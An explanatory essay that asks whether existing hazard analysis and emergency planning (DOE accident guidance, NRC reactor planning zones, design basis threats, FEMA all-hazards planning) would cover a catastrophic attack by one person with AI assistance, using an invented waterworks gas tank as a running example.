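# Can existing hazard and accident planning cover catastrophic AI misuse by one person?

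## Hazard analysis, planning bases and what it means to bound a harm

In hazard analysis, a branch of safety engineering, analysts work out how a site or activity could hurt people, how badly and how often. Emergency planners use the results to decide how far from the site they must prepare and how fast they must act. Both groups deal mostly with accidents, such as those caused by a broken pipe, an operator's mistake or an earthquake. AI systems that give technical help to almost anyone have raised the question of whether this work also covers one person who causes the same kind of harm on purpose.

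Suppose a town's waterworks keeps a tank of toxic gas. Engineers have analysed an accidental release from the tank, and the town has a plan for it, with sirens, evacuation routes and an arrangement with the hospital. Then one person, with help from an AI system, sets out to release the gas. A safety engineer may say that the town needs no new analysis, because the cloud would be no bigger than the one in the existing plan and would injure people in the same way. A security analyst may reply that intent changes how likely the release is, whether the shut-off valves still work and whether anyone gives warning. Much of this disagreement depends on how the engineers determined the size of the accidental release.

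### The parts of an accident

A hazard is a source of possible harm. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014), a standard for sites that handle nuclear material without running a reactor, limits the word to a material, an energy source or an operation, regardless of how likely an accident is. The tank of gas is a hazard even if it never leaks, and so is a pathogen in a freezer. By extension, an AI capability that would help someone cause mass harm is also a hazard.

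The initiating event is the first event in the chain that leads from the hazard to the harm. The standard gives an earthquake and an electric short as examples. A person deliberately opening a valve can also be an initiating event, although the result is not an accident in the usual sense. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendations for Analyzing Accidents under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2002), written for the environmental reviews that US law requires of federal projects, restricts the term "accident" to unplanned events and covers deliberate destruction in a separate attachment.

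An accident scenario is the whole chain of events, from the initiating event to the injuries. Its consequence is the harm at the end, which the department wants analysts to express as deaths or illness rather than only as a dose. Its frequency is how many times per year analysts expect it to happen. Over a long period, frequency and probability differ. A storm with a frequency of one in 100 years has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/100)^100, or about 63 percent, of striking at least once in a century.

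The department multiplies probability by consequence to get expected harm, which it calls risk. It tells analysts to report both factors alongside the product, because the product alone doesn't show whether the harm is a frequent nuisance or a rare disaster.

### An accident analysis, step by step

Analysts begin by listing hazards. Under the 2014 standard, they record the largest quantity of each dangerous material that the site stores or uses, based on vessel sizes, past inventories and similar records. For the waterworks, they record the tank's full capacity, say ten tonnes.

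They then choose scenarios. For each one they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of every later failure, given what has already gone wrong. Suppose that a pipe leaks once in 100 years, that the shut-off valve sticks once in 1,000 leaks, and that a second barrier fails once in every 1,000 times the valve has stuck. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the ordinary one:

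| Scenario | Approximate frequency per year | Gas released |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe leaks, valve closes | 1 in 100 | 0.1 tonnes |
| Pipe leaks, valve sticks, second barrier holds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 tonne |
| Pipe leaks, valve sticks, second barrier fails | 1 in 100 million | 10 tonnes |

Analysts next drop scenarios whose frequency falls below a screening threshold. In its 2002 guidance, the U.S. Department of Energy treats scenarios rarer than one in a million per year as generally unimportant for decisions about a facility, because such an event has only about three chances in 100,000 of occurring during a 30-year life. Analysts should still consider scenarios between one in a million and one in ten million per year if the consequences could be very large, but will rarely need to consider anything rarer. They would therefore drop the loss of the whole tank, at one in 100 million per year.

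For the scenarios that remain, analysts estimate how far the gas travels, who is in its path and what it does to them. The department generally recommends assuming median weather and keeps unfavourable weather for exceptional cases, because it considers that combining several pessimistic assumptions gives unrealistic results.

Last, analysts keep the worst remaining case as an outer limit. They call it the maximum credible event, and the department calls it the maximum reasonably foreseeable accident. It is milder than a true worst case, which the department regards as usually too remote or speculative to help a decision maker. Analysts can then "bound" other scenarios, which means setting them aside by showing that their consequences are no worse than those of this case.

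"Bounding" also has a related meaning in 1996 guidance reprinted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Mini-guidance Articles from Lessons Learned Quarterly Reports* (2000), where a bounding analysis is one whose simplifying assumptions are certain to overestimate the impact. The department accepts the method when better information is unobtainable, or when even a pessimistic estimate shows that an impact is trivial. It forbids analysts from bounding the impacts of future projects that nobody has proposed and then arguing that those projects need no analysis of their own.

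Bounding can also hide an important risk. In a draft environmental review of Los Alamos National Laboratory, analysts set aside fires at individual buildings because other accidents bounded them, and they did not analyse a wildfire across the whole site. A forester from the neighbouring national forest raised this at a public hearing. The team then estimated that such a wildfire would occur about once in ten years and that its radiation would cause 0.34 cancer deaths, compared with about 230 for a very large earthquake expected less than once in about 33,000 years. Per year, however, the wildfire would cause 0.034 expected deaths and the earthquake less than 0.01. The laboratory cleared trees and other fuel from around key buildings before a wildfire burned about 30 percent of the site in May 2000.

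The same arithmetic applies to the waterworks. A deliberate release no larger than the accident in the plan may still add more expected harm than that accident if people attempt it often enough.

### Physical limits and screening thresholds

The waterworks has two possible bounds on a release. Ten tonnes is a physical limit, because it is everything in the tank. One tonne is the largest release left after screening, and it is a bound only if one accepts that losing the whole tank is too rare to consider.

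A physical limit on the size of a release holds no matter what causes the release. A ten-tonne tank can release at most ten tonnes, whether or not the person causing the release has help from an AI system. If the town planned for the full ten tonnes, the safety engineer is right about the size of the release.

The one-tonne bound depends on frequencies calculated by multiplying the probabilities of separate mechanical failures. If someone who means to empty the tank can defeat both barriers, each of the two one-in-1,000 probabilities rises towards one, and the frequency of the scenario becomes the rate at which people try this and succeed. Records of valve failures cannot be used to estimate that rate. The department concedes the difficulty in its 2002 guidance, where it calls the number of possible attacks limitless and their likelihood unknowable.

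Official methods differ in how much they rely on frequency. The department still supports its 2014 standard with the *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in April 2026. Under that standard, analysts first evaluate each scenario as though the preventive and mitigating controls were absent. This approach and the use of maximum inventories bring the estimate close to a physical limit, though analysts may still assume certain starting conditions. The 2002 guidance gives more weight to frequency.

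That guidance also includes sample text for a review of nuclear waste shipments, in which the worst accident that passed the screen did not bound a deliberate attack. Analysts considered accidents more likely than one in ten million per year and estimated that the worst would cause five cancer deaths for a rail shipment and one for a truck. They estimated that a saboteur attacking a shipment with a device in a large city would cause about 50 deaths. The sabotage estimate's highly conservative assumptions may explain part of the gap. The department reports other reviews in which severe accidents did bound the attack, and some in which the attack was worse than the accidents but similar in magnitude.

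Physical limits also have gaps. The size of a tank caps the amount of gas released, but the number of people hurt also depends on the wind, the time of day and how many people are downwind. Median weather is a fair assumption for an accident, which happens on a random day, but not for an attack, because the attacker can choose the day. A limit for one site does not cover two sites attacked together, or material brought from elsewhere. Physical limits are weakest for a contagious pathogen, because the quantity in the freezer is a poor guide to how many people eventually fall ill.

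### A planning basis: the zones around US reactors

A planning basis is the range of events, with their size and timing, that an emergency plan has to handle. The emergency planning zones around American nuclear power plants come from *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency* (1978), a report by a joint task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency. Engineers call it NUREG-0396.

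In 1976, state radiation officials asked the commission to determine the most severe accident they should plan for. The task force declined to name one because each accident would differ in kind and degree. The options it saw ranged from no planning, on the ground that serious releases are unlikely, to planning for the worst physically possible accident, however improbable. It chose a middle course, basing planning on the consequences of a spectrum of accidents, "tempered by probability considerations".

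The result was two zones around each plant. Within about 10 miles, authorities prepare to shelter or evacuate people before a radioactive cloud reaches them. Within about 50 miles, they prepare to keep people from consuming contaminated milk, food and water, for instance by switching dairy cows to stored feed.

The task force gave several reasons for choosing 10 miles. The first came from design basis accidents, the ones a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. For the most serious of these, analysts assumed that all the noble gases and half the radioactive iodine in the core entered the containment building, which then leaked at a specified rate. They also assumed weather so unfavourable that doses would be lower 95 percent of the time. Beyond 10 miles, doses at every site in the study stayed at or below the upper levels at which officials should act to protect the public (5 rem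 to the whole body and 25 rem to the thyroid).

The task force then considered core-melt accidents, whose probability an earlier federal study had put at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. If the core melted, there was about a 30 percent chance that someone 10 miles away would receive a dose above the protective levels. Multiplying the two gives 1.5 in 100,000 per reactor per year, though the task force warned that the uncertainty was large. In the worst melts, where the containment fails and the release goes straight into the air, doses above those levels could extend much further, but most early deaths would still fall within about 10 miles. Detailed preparation inside the zone would also give officials a base for improvising beyond it.

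For food, the task force judged that shifting winds and fallout along the way would generally keep significant contamination within about 50 miles. It also expected the government to lower the dose at which farmers should protect milk. Under the old dose, it would have recommended a distance of about 25 miles.

An accident's effects could extend beyond either zone. The task force calculated about a 1 percent chance that, within the next 500 reactor-years of operation in the United States, an accident would push doses above the protective levels outside the zones. It opposed specific plans for the most severe and improbable accidents, but asked planners to consider whether plans for smaller accidents could be expanded. It did not recommend stockpiles of protective equipment or special medical provision for the public. In a large accident, federal agencies would bring in additional resources.

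NRC and EPA defined a planning basis by distance, timing and the radioactive materials involved. They expected a release to start between half an hour and a day after the initiating event, and the cloud to take another one to four hours to travel 10 miles. By that standard, a deliberate release at the waterworks could be the same size as the accident and still fall outside the town's planning basis if it began with less warning than the planners had allowed for.

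The zones were only a recommendation in 1978. The commission wrote them into its regulations in 1980, according to NIRS, an advocacy group that wants larger zones. A copy of the rules that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still refers readers to NUREG-0396 on the zones.

### Threat models and catastrophic harm

A hazard analysis starts from the tank and works outwards, while a threat model starts from the attacker and describes who might attack, with what means, by which route and to what effect. Guards at some facilities train against a formal version, the design basis threat, which specifies the attacker they must be able to defeat. For the waterworks, a threat model would cover what the person knows, whether he can reach the tank, which barriers he can disable and how much the AI system adds to his ability (his uplift).

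A single malicious actor is one person who sets out to cause harm. Working alone limits the person's labour, money and range of skills. An AI system might supply some of the missing skills, but it does not increase the amount of hazardous gas in a storage tank, which limits how much the person could release.

Harm is catastrophic when one event or connected series of events kills or gravely injures so many people, or destroys so much, that local emergency services cannot cope on their own. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. A release of ten tonnes of gas could meet it in a crowded town but fall far short of it on an empty plain.

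## The case that existing hazard categories already cover one malicious person

The safety engineer at the waterworks can accept that someone might attack the tank. She argues that the release itself does the harm, so a plan large enough for the release is large enough whatever causes it.

The number of people hurt depends on how much gas escapes, how long the town has between the first warning and the arrival of the cloud, and how many people are in the cloud's path. The initiating event can change the harm only by changing one of these quantities. If engineers show that no event can release more gas, leave less warning time or expose more people than the plan allows for, then the plan covers every attacker, including one nobody has imagined, whether or not an AI system helped him.

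This approach doesn't require estimating how often attacks will happen, which is the hardest number in security analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges in *Emergency Preparedness in Response to Terrorism*, a web page last reviewed in August 2024, that terrorist threats may affect the chance of a reactor accident and that nobody can currently estimate that chance with reasonable confidence. Officials can still decide how large an emergency plan should be, because they carry it out only once a release has begun or looks likely. They would need the frequency of attacks to decide how much to spend on preventing them, and the engineer's argument doesn't settle that question.

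A plan based on the release also covers attackers too strong for the guards. NRC (2003) described the design basis threat as the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against under existing law. A larger attack is conceivable, and the public would then depend on the emergency zones around the plant.

### The 1996 finding on sabotage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relied on this argument when it prepared to renew the licences of American reactors. A licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for up to 20 more. To avoid studying the same environmental questions at every plant, the NRC answered many of them once, in its *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* (1996). The chapter on accidents sets out methods for estimating the risk at each existing plant over the 20 additional years.

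The commission's few sentences on sabotage became important in a lawsuit over the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. Roth (2009), writing for a federal appeals court in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, quoted them in full. The commission said that its security rules gave reasonable assurance that the risk of sabotage was small, and that it did not reasonably expect sabotage, although it could not quantify the threat accurately. If sabotage did occur, the commission expected the core damage and the releases to be "no worse than those expected from internally initiated events", meaning accidents that begin inside the plant, for instance with a failed pump.

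Only the claim about consequences is a bounding argument. The commission gave no calculation for it in those sentences, but it is plausible because a saboteur who disabled every safety system would cause much the same accident as the worst core melts that analysts had already studied for the emergency zones. The claims about likelihood are weaker because they depend on confidence in the guards and on a judgement about what attackers would try, made five years before the attacks of September 2001.

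AmerGen, the company that ran Oyster Creek, applied to renew the plant's license in 2005. New Jersey asked the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the plant, including ways to limit the core melts that might follow. The NRC refused, arguing that the risk of attack depended on political, social and economic factors outside its licensing process. It also considered the study redundant, because it had already strengthened security, made the 1996 finding and assessed ways to reduce severe accidents at Oyster Creek itself. NRC staff had repeated the 1996 finding almost word for word in their environmental review of the plant.

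Roth upheld the refusal on two grounds, either of which would have been enough. The first was that renewing the licence was not a close enough cause of a hypothetical attack. The second was that the NRC had already considered the effects of an attack and found them no worse than those of a severe accident, and New Jersey had neither offered evidence against that finding nor shown that a more meaningful analysis was possible. The judges accepted the finding without testing the engineering themselves, because the state had not rebutted it. A rebuttal was difficult because the NRC had written its findings on severe accidents into its regulations, which a party to a licensing hearing cannot challenge without a waiver. The Department of Energy later used a similar argument for a biological laboratory at Livermore, California, and opponents there also went to court.

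### The review after September 2001

After September 2001, the NRC commissioned new studies of attacks on nuclear plants by land, water and air. On 29 August 2003 its chairman, Nils Diaz, wrote in a letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security that the studies would not be complete until the autumn, but that the planning basis was already clearly valid for the timing and magnitude of the radiological consequences of an attack on a reactor or a pool of used fuel. On 23 September, NRC staff concluded in SECY-03-0165, a paper for the commissioners, that the basis for emergency planning remained valid.

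*Recommended Enhancements of Emergency Preparedness and Response at Nuclear Power Plants*, a later paper by the NRC's executive director for operations (Reyes, 2005), gives the physical reasoning behind that conclusion. A terrorist act "cannot affect core physics", he wrote, so it cannot make a core melt faster or produce a larger source term (the radioactive material that escapes) than analysts had already considered. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps giving off heat as radioactive material in it decays. An attacker can cut off the cooling, but he cannot make the material decay faster or add more of it to the core. The ten tonnes in the waterworks tank set the same kind of limit.

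The limit applies only to the time between the loss of cooling and the melting of the core, not to the time between the first sign of trouble and the loss of cooling. In an accident, operators may see equipment fail one piece at a time as the plant's alert levels rise in steps. Reyes acknowledged that in an attack the events before core damage could follow a different pace or order, and that attackers plan to maximise damage and loss of life. His staff kept the planning basis but proposed changes to how plants carry out their plans.

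Other NRC documents give only a general description of the evidence. According to NRC's *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2011), vulnerability studies found that releases caused by hostile action would be no more severe, in timing or magnitude, than those in the accident sequences already used to set the planning basis. In another summary, NRC reports that it worked with national experts to predict the realistic consequences of attacks, including one with a large commercial aircraft. For the facilities they analysed, they found a low likelihood that an attack would both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. If an aircraft attack did cause a release, plant staff would still have time to act to limit it.

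These findings support the bound but don't fully establish it. A realistic prediction estimates what would probably happen, but a bound must also hold in bad cases. The NRC also limited its statement about likelihood to the plants in the study.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading SECY-03-0165, because the NRC has not published it. The NRC's official list, *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2003*, skips from SECY-03-0163 to SECY-03-0166. The commission says it withholds the papers whose numbers are missing, for reasons that include classified and security-related information. The case for secrecy is obvious, since a detailed account of which attacks damage a reactor would help an attacker. Independent engineers can check the argument about core physics against published reactor science, but they cannot see which attacks the staff considered or how much warning each one gave.

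### All-hazards planning

The NRC's argument concerns one kind of facility. Emergency managers apply similar reasoning to whole communities and call it all-hazards planning. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the American version for state, local, tribal and territorial planners in *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), also known as Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101.

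FEMA advises planners to identify the tasks common to many emergencies and put them in a base plan, instead of writing a unique plan for every hazard or threat. For example, floods, wildfires and releases of hazardous material differ in how fast they arrive and how large an area they affect, but all of them may lead a community to evacuate people and open shelters, which involves the same general tasks each time. By this reasoning, the town with the waterworks needs only one evacuation plan, whether the gas escapes because of corrosion or because someone releases it deliberately.

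Planners have practical reasons to distrust separate plans. FEMA's guide lists 19 annexes for particular hazards, from drought to civil unrest. A town that wrote a complete plan for each would describe its shelters 19 times and correct 19 documents whenever a shelter closed. Its firefighters would also have to remember which plan applied while they were still finding out what had happened. FEMA believes experienced staff are most likely to understand and properly carry out arrangements that can grow or shrink with the emergency. It warns against plans so detailed that people must follow them exactly, because real events rarely happen as planned.

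FEMA still takes the cause of an emergency into account. Its 19 annexes include one for terrorism and one for cyber incidents, and it groups both with civil unrest as human-caused incidents. It groups biological incidents and pandemics with natural hazards, and power outages and radiological incidents with technological ones. It also wants planners to test their plans against scenarios of different types and sizes, and to record any exceptional measures and the conditions that would trigger them.

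Anyone who cites all-hazards planning to argue against a new category for AI could therefore make either of two claims. The strong claim is that accident plans are enough. The more modest claim is that existing categories already include attacks, so planners can deal with an AI-assisted attacker in the base plan and the terrorism or cyber annex. FEMA's guide supports the modest claim much better than the strong one, but it deals chiefly with what officials do in an emergency, such as evacuating people, rather than with stopping someone from causing one.

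### The argument applied to AI

Applied to AI, the argument is that AI may make an attack on the waterworks more likely, but it only adds a new cause of a harm planners already know. Money and attention should therefore go to defences that work whatever the cause, such as a stronger barrier, a gas detector or spare hospital capacity, because these also protect the town from corrosion, operator error and attackers who don't use AI.

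The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a prominent version of this case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people should treat AI as a tool whose effects spread through society over decades, as those of electricity did, and they reject the idea that it is a separate and potentially superintelligent species. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a brittle defence against misuse that better training is unlikely to fix.

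Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, at the points where an attacker has to act on the world, because the harm in a request often depends on facts the model does not have. They use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to steal a password or gain access to a computer. The criminal may ask an AI system to gather public information about an employee and write a persuasive email, but a salesperson may ask for the same things. Refusing both requests would make the model much less useful, while granting both would help the criminal. The downstream defences against phishing include the filters that email providers already run, which examine the message and its links and so can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it.

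The two authors apply the same point to policy and favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose a general policy of restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies' safeguards, and a single failure could affect everyone. Safety engineers likewise prefer several independent barriers to one.

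The NRC compared attacks with accidents and concluded that the releases from attacks would be no larger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue about where defences work best, but they set no comparable limit on what one person could do. A reader could accept their whole argument and still think the town's plan is too small.

The argument does not remove the need for threat models either. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a way to judge the marginal risk of AI models that anyone can download. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who might misuse the model and with what resources, then considers how large the risk already was, which defences exist and what the model adds. Under this method, the analyst can conclude that existing defences are enough only after analysing the threat.

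### What the argument assumes

Whether existing plans cover one malicious person depends first on whether planners have already listed the hazard. Engineers at the waterworks recorded the tank, so they can plan for its contents. Planners based the zones around American reactors on accidents in the reactor core. Pools of used fuel are a different source of radiation, and the NRC analysed them separately. It concluded that the pools are difficult to damage and that, even if an attack damaged the fuel, current analyses show the planning basis covers the timing and magnitude of a release. The finding about reactor cores could not have established that the planning basis also covers the pools.

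People who hold this position expect the harm from AI misuse to fall under a familiar heading, such as a chemical release, a disease outbreak or a power cut. Their argument is strong when an attacker uses AI to exploit something that already exists, like the tank, but weaker if AI helps someone make a thing that appears in no inventory, such as a pathogen with properties that health officials have not prepared for. A biological annex would still list the right functions for officials to perform, but they could not use it to estimate how many people might fall ill.

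The bound must also be physical, like the one that core physics sets, and not depend on how rarely equipment fails. Many of the harms people fear from AI misuse have no obvious equivalent of the tank. The damage from a cyberattack, for example, depends on how many organisations run the same vulnerable software and how quickly they can repair it. Planners can estimate both, but the estimates change as organisations buy new systems.

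The remaining assumption is that emergencies do not happen together in numbers that nobody planned for. Accident analysts have good reason to make it. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and if accidents at two particular reactors are independent, the probability that both cores melt in the same week at some point in a given year is

52 × (1/20,000 × 1/52)², or about one in 21 billion.

Any ordinary screening threshold would exclude the pair of events. The calculation fails if one person chooses to attack both reactors in the same week, because the two events then have a common cause. In the attachment to his 2005 paper, Reyes described coordinated attacks on several facilities as "a realistic possibility". His staff objected to a rule that gave a plant up to an hour to report a threat, because the delay could keep the NRC from warning other plants in time.

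One person working alone would struggle to attack two guarded reactors at once. The assumption that one person can attack only one site at a time is harder to defend for attacks that need no physical presence, since software can act in many places at once. Each town's plan may be adequate for an attack on its own waterworks and still fail if ten towns request the same federal specialist teams on the same night.

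### The charge of complacency

People who hold this position would tell critics that it still allows for defences against attackers, because the bound determines only the size of the emergency plan. The NRC accepted the bound and also tightened security. In April 2003 it ordered plants to protect themselves against a revised design basis threat. It had also resumed exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's defences, and the August 2003 letter reports exercises at nine sites, with plans to test every site once every three years. The commission used a threat model to prepare the guards and a consequence bound to plan for the public. Its record is a precedent for keeping the same emergency zones, but it gives little support for doing without threat models.

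Emergency managers would add that towns have limited attention. A town that spends a year writing a plan for an AI-assisted poisoner may neglect the siren it would need in any toxic release. If the town predicted the wrong threat, the special plan is wasted, but the siren is still useful in the next flood. This argument is strong when the special plan would mostly repeat the base plan, but less persuasive when the attack would require something the base plan lacks.

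Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that "normal" means harmless. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and both transformed society. They support substantial work on defences and disagree with other researchers largely about where that work should go.

People who hold this position can also ask critics to name a consequence that exceeds the plan. The court put much the same burden on New Jersey in the Oyster Creek case. This is reasonable when both sides can examine the same analysis. At the waterworks, a critic can look up the tank's capacity and compare it with the release in the town's plan. But a critic who doubts the NRC's finding on the timing of attacks would need the studies behind it, which the commission keeps secret.

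## The case for separate threat models

The security analyst at the waterworks accepts that a ten-tonne tank can release at most ten tonnes. He objects to the one-tonne limit, and to any other plan based on how often engineers expect accidents to happen, because an attacker can deliberately combine failures and weather that the engineers thought too unlikely to coincide.

### The attacker chooses the conditions

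An accident meets the worst conditions only by chance. Suppose that the waterworks has a large leak once in 10,000 years, that the wind blows towards the crowded part of town 10 percent of the time, and that the barrier meant to contain the gas fails in 5 percent of leaks. The figures are again invented. The frequency of all three together is

1/10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 in 10 million per year.

This is half the one-in-a-million threshold in the Department of Energy's 2002 guidance, so analysts would normally drop the scenario unless its consequences could be very large.

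Someone planning the release can wait for the right wind and disable the barrier beforehand, so the frequency of a deliberate release depends only on how often people manage to start the leak. Analysts disagree about whether anyone can estimate that rate. For comparison, the table uses the frequency of the accidental leak as an assumed value.

| Cause of the leak | Chance of the worst wind | Chance that the barrier fails | Frequency per million years |
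|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Attacker who only waits for the wind | 100% | 5% | 5 |
| Attacker who only disables the barrier | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Attacker who does both | 100% | 100% | 100 |

An attacker who does both makes the scenario 200 times as frequent as the accident. Even if attacks were 100 times rarer than the table assumes, the scenario's frequency would only fall back to the threshold.

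Real attackers have less control than this. Disabling a barrier may require access to the site or set off an alarm, and waiting gives other people time to notice. But the wait need not be long. If the bad wind blows on one day in ten, and each day's weather is independent, there is a 96 percent chance that it will blow at least once in 30 days. Weather tends to persist, so the true chance would be somewhat lower.

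Maintenance records can't show how often a barrier fails when someone is trying to defeat it, but mock attacks on nuclear plants give some idea. Edwin Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long pressed for stricter nuclear security. His *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998. At 27 of them, or 47 percent, guards failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security before the test.

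Guards did better in later exercises. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* counts 23 inspections with mock attacks in 2012. In one of them, the attackers simulated the loss of a complete set of key safety components. The two series belonged to different programmes, so better security may not explain the whole difference. The attackers were trained teams, so their success rate is a poor guide to what one person could do.

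An attacker who chooses the conditions can exceed a bound that leaves out unlikely conditions, but not one set by what is physically possible. If the town has planned for ten tonnes of gas, the worst wind and no working barrier, he can't cause anything worse than the plan assumes. If it has planned for ten tonnes in median weather, its estimate of the release is still high enough, but it may have underestimated how many people would be hurt.

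### Adaptation, repeated attempts and several targets

Attackers also respond to defences. The planners of the September 2001 attacks had considered striking a nuclear plant near New York. Lyman, citing the official inquiry, writes that they decided against it partly because they wrongly believed the airspace around it was protected. Strong buildings don't make an earthquake less likely to hit a town, but strong defences at a waterworks may lead an attacker to choose the next town instead. An analysis of one site at a time would miss this added risk to the second town and so overstate the overall benefit of the first town's defences.

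Adaptation by an attacker changes how often attacks occur and how likely a barrier is to fail, so it too undermines a screened bound. It cannot increase the amount of gas in the tank, but that physical limit does not stop it from shortening the warning. Someone who has read the town's plan may know which signs the operators watch for.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and 20 have a 64 percent chance. The chance is higher if the attacker learns from his failures and lower if the defenders repair the weakness he tried to use. The police may also arrest him after the first attempt, so one person making physical attacks is unlikely to get 20 tries. But attempts over a network can fail without anyone noticing, and AI agents might make many at once. Repetition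 can therefore raise a scenario's probability back above the screening threshold, though it doesn't change the size of the largest single release.

An attack on several sites can exceed even a physical limit, because the limit applies to one site. Ten towns that each have a ten-tonne tank hold 100 tonnes in total. An engineer could restore the limit by adding up every tank in the country, but no emergency service could prepare for that total. To choose a smaller number, she would have to judge how many sites one person could reach at about the same time, which depends on the attacker.

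### Harms outside every inventory

Neither kind of bound works for harms that aren't on any accident list. The engineer has no analysed scenario to compare them with, and she can't set a physical limit without knowing what material or system would cause the harm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy for one person to make. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known beforehand that they would be hard to make.

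According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He means deaths on the scale of 15 percent of the world's population, far more than any waterworks could cause. He considers today's world vulnerable because states have a limited ability to prevent crime, countries have a limited ability to act together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too.

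The last of these matters most for a single malicious actor. Suppose a million people could use some destructive technology, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The probability that at least one tries that year is about 63 percent, even though almost everyone is harmless.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker drew on the technology writer Kevin Kelly to counter this kind of fear. He argued that the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to turn it into a weapon, and that a larger group gives society more chances to stop an attack. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern because they have needed the resources of a state. The argument is weaker as a prediction because it assumes that an attacker needs other people. If an AI system could do those people's work, the protection Pinker describes would shrink.

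Bostrom's argument gives planners a reason to look beyond the inventory, but it doesn't help them decide what to prepare for. He gives no date by which a black ball must appear, and a town can't decide how large a hospital it needs without knowing which technology to plan for.

### Malicious acts in safety reports

ARIA's *Accident Study Findings On Malicious Acts Perpetrated In Industrial Facilities* (2015) suggests that safety engineers often don't examine deliberate acts routinely, which makes the analyst's case more important. It describes malice as a cause "often overlooked in risk analyses and safety reports". ARIA is a French government database of industrial accidents, and the study draws on 850 that involved malicious acts. Such acts account for 4 percent of accidents at "classified facilities", the sites that France regulates because of the danger or nuisance they pose. The study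 considers ordinary malicious acts as well as the attacks on major chemical sites that make the news.

The 4 percent figure is modest support for separate models. If malicious acts did the same average harm as other accidents, an analyst who left them out would understate the total by only 4 percent. The omission would be serious only if malicious acts caused a larger share of the worst outcomes, and a count of accidents can't show whether they do. The finding about safety reports is harder for the engineer to answer. She can fairly say that a report can bound the consequences of a cause without mentioning it, but somebody still has to check that the bound covers them.

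### The design basis threat

American nuclear plants plan their security around design basis threats, which are official descriptions of the attacker. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, these threats have been part of its regulations since 1979, and a plant's protection must defend against them "with high assurance".

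The public version appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*. It covers theft of nuclear material and sabotage that releases radiation. The outside attackers may come as one group, several groups or individuals using separate entry points. They have military training, are willing to die, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. The rule also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack. It doesn't mention simultaneous attacks on several plants.

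The rule refers to insiders in two places. The outside attackers may have a knowledgeable accomplice, who gives them information or actively helps by opening doors and disabling alarms. The rule also lists "An internal threat" as a separate item, so plants must prepare for an insider acting without an outside force. This insider is the rule's closest match to a single malicious actor, and he is already past many of the barriers that would stop a stranger. The public text gives no further detail about him. According to the Congressional Research Service, the attackers' specific attributes, such as their weapons, are set out in classified documents.

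Under the rule, the plant's defenders plan for attackers who already know enough to identify the equipment they need to destroy. An AI system that explained how a reactor's safety systems work would therefore give attackers little that the defenders had not already allowed for. The waterworks has no such rule. If its safety depends partly on strangers not knowing which valve matters, the same kind of explanation could help an attacker much more.

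The nuclear threat model has an upper limit as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) excuses an applicant for a reactor licence from providing protection specifically against attacks by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". The section doesn't give this duty to anyone else. People often summarise it as leaving such attacks to the government, but the government's role comes from the commission's explanations, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. The commission said it mainly wanted to make clear that private owners need not defend against attacks that typically only foreign militaries could carry out.

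The words "other person" could include someone acting alone. The section doesn't define an enemy of the United States, so its text doesn't make clear when the owner stops being responsible for protecting against a lone attacker. The commission has kept the exemption for new types of reactor in § 53.110 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts*.

The commission left aircraft attacks out of its design basis threat but still required plants and reactor designers to plan for the consequences, much as the safety engineer would advise. When it revised the design basis threat in 2007, it excluded these attacks because it considered them beyond the reasonable responsibility of a private security force and said that the military and other federal bodies dealt with airborne threats. But it had already ordered every plant in 2002 to prepare for large fires and explosions from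 any cause, including aircraft. In 2009 it also required designers of new reactors to show that the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact after a large airliner hit the plant.

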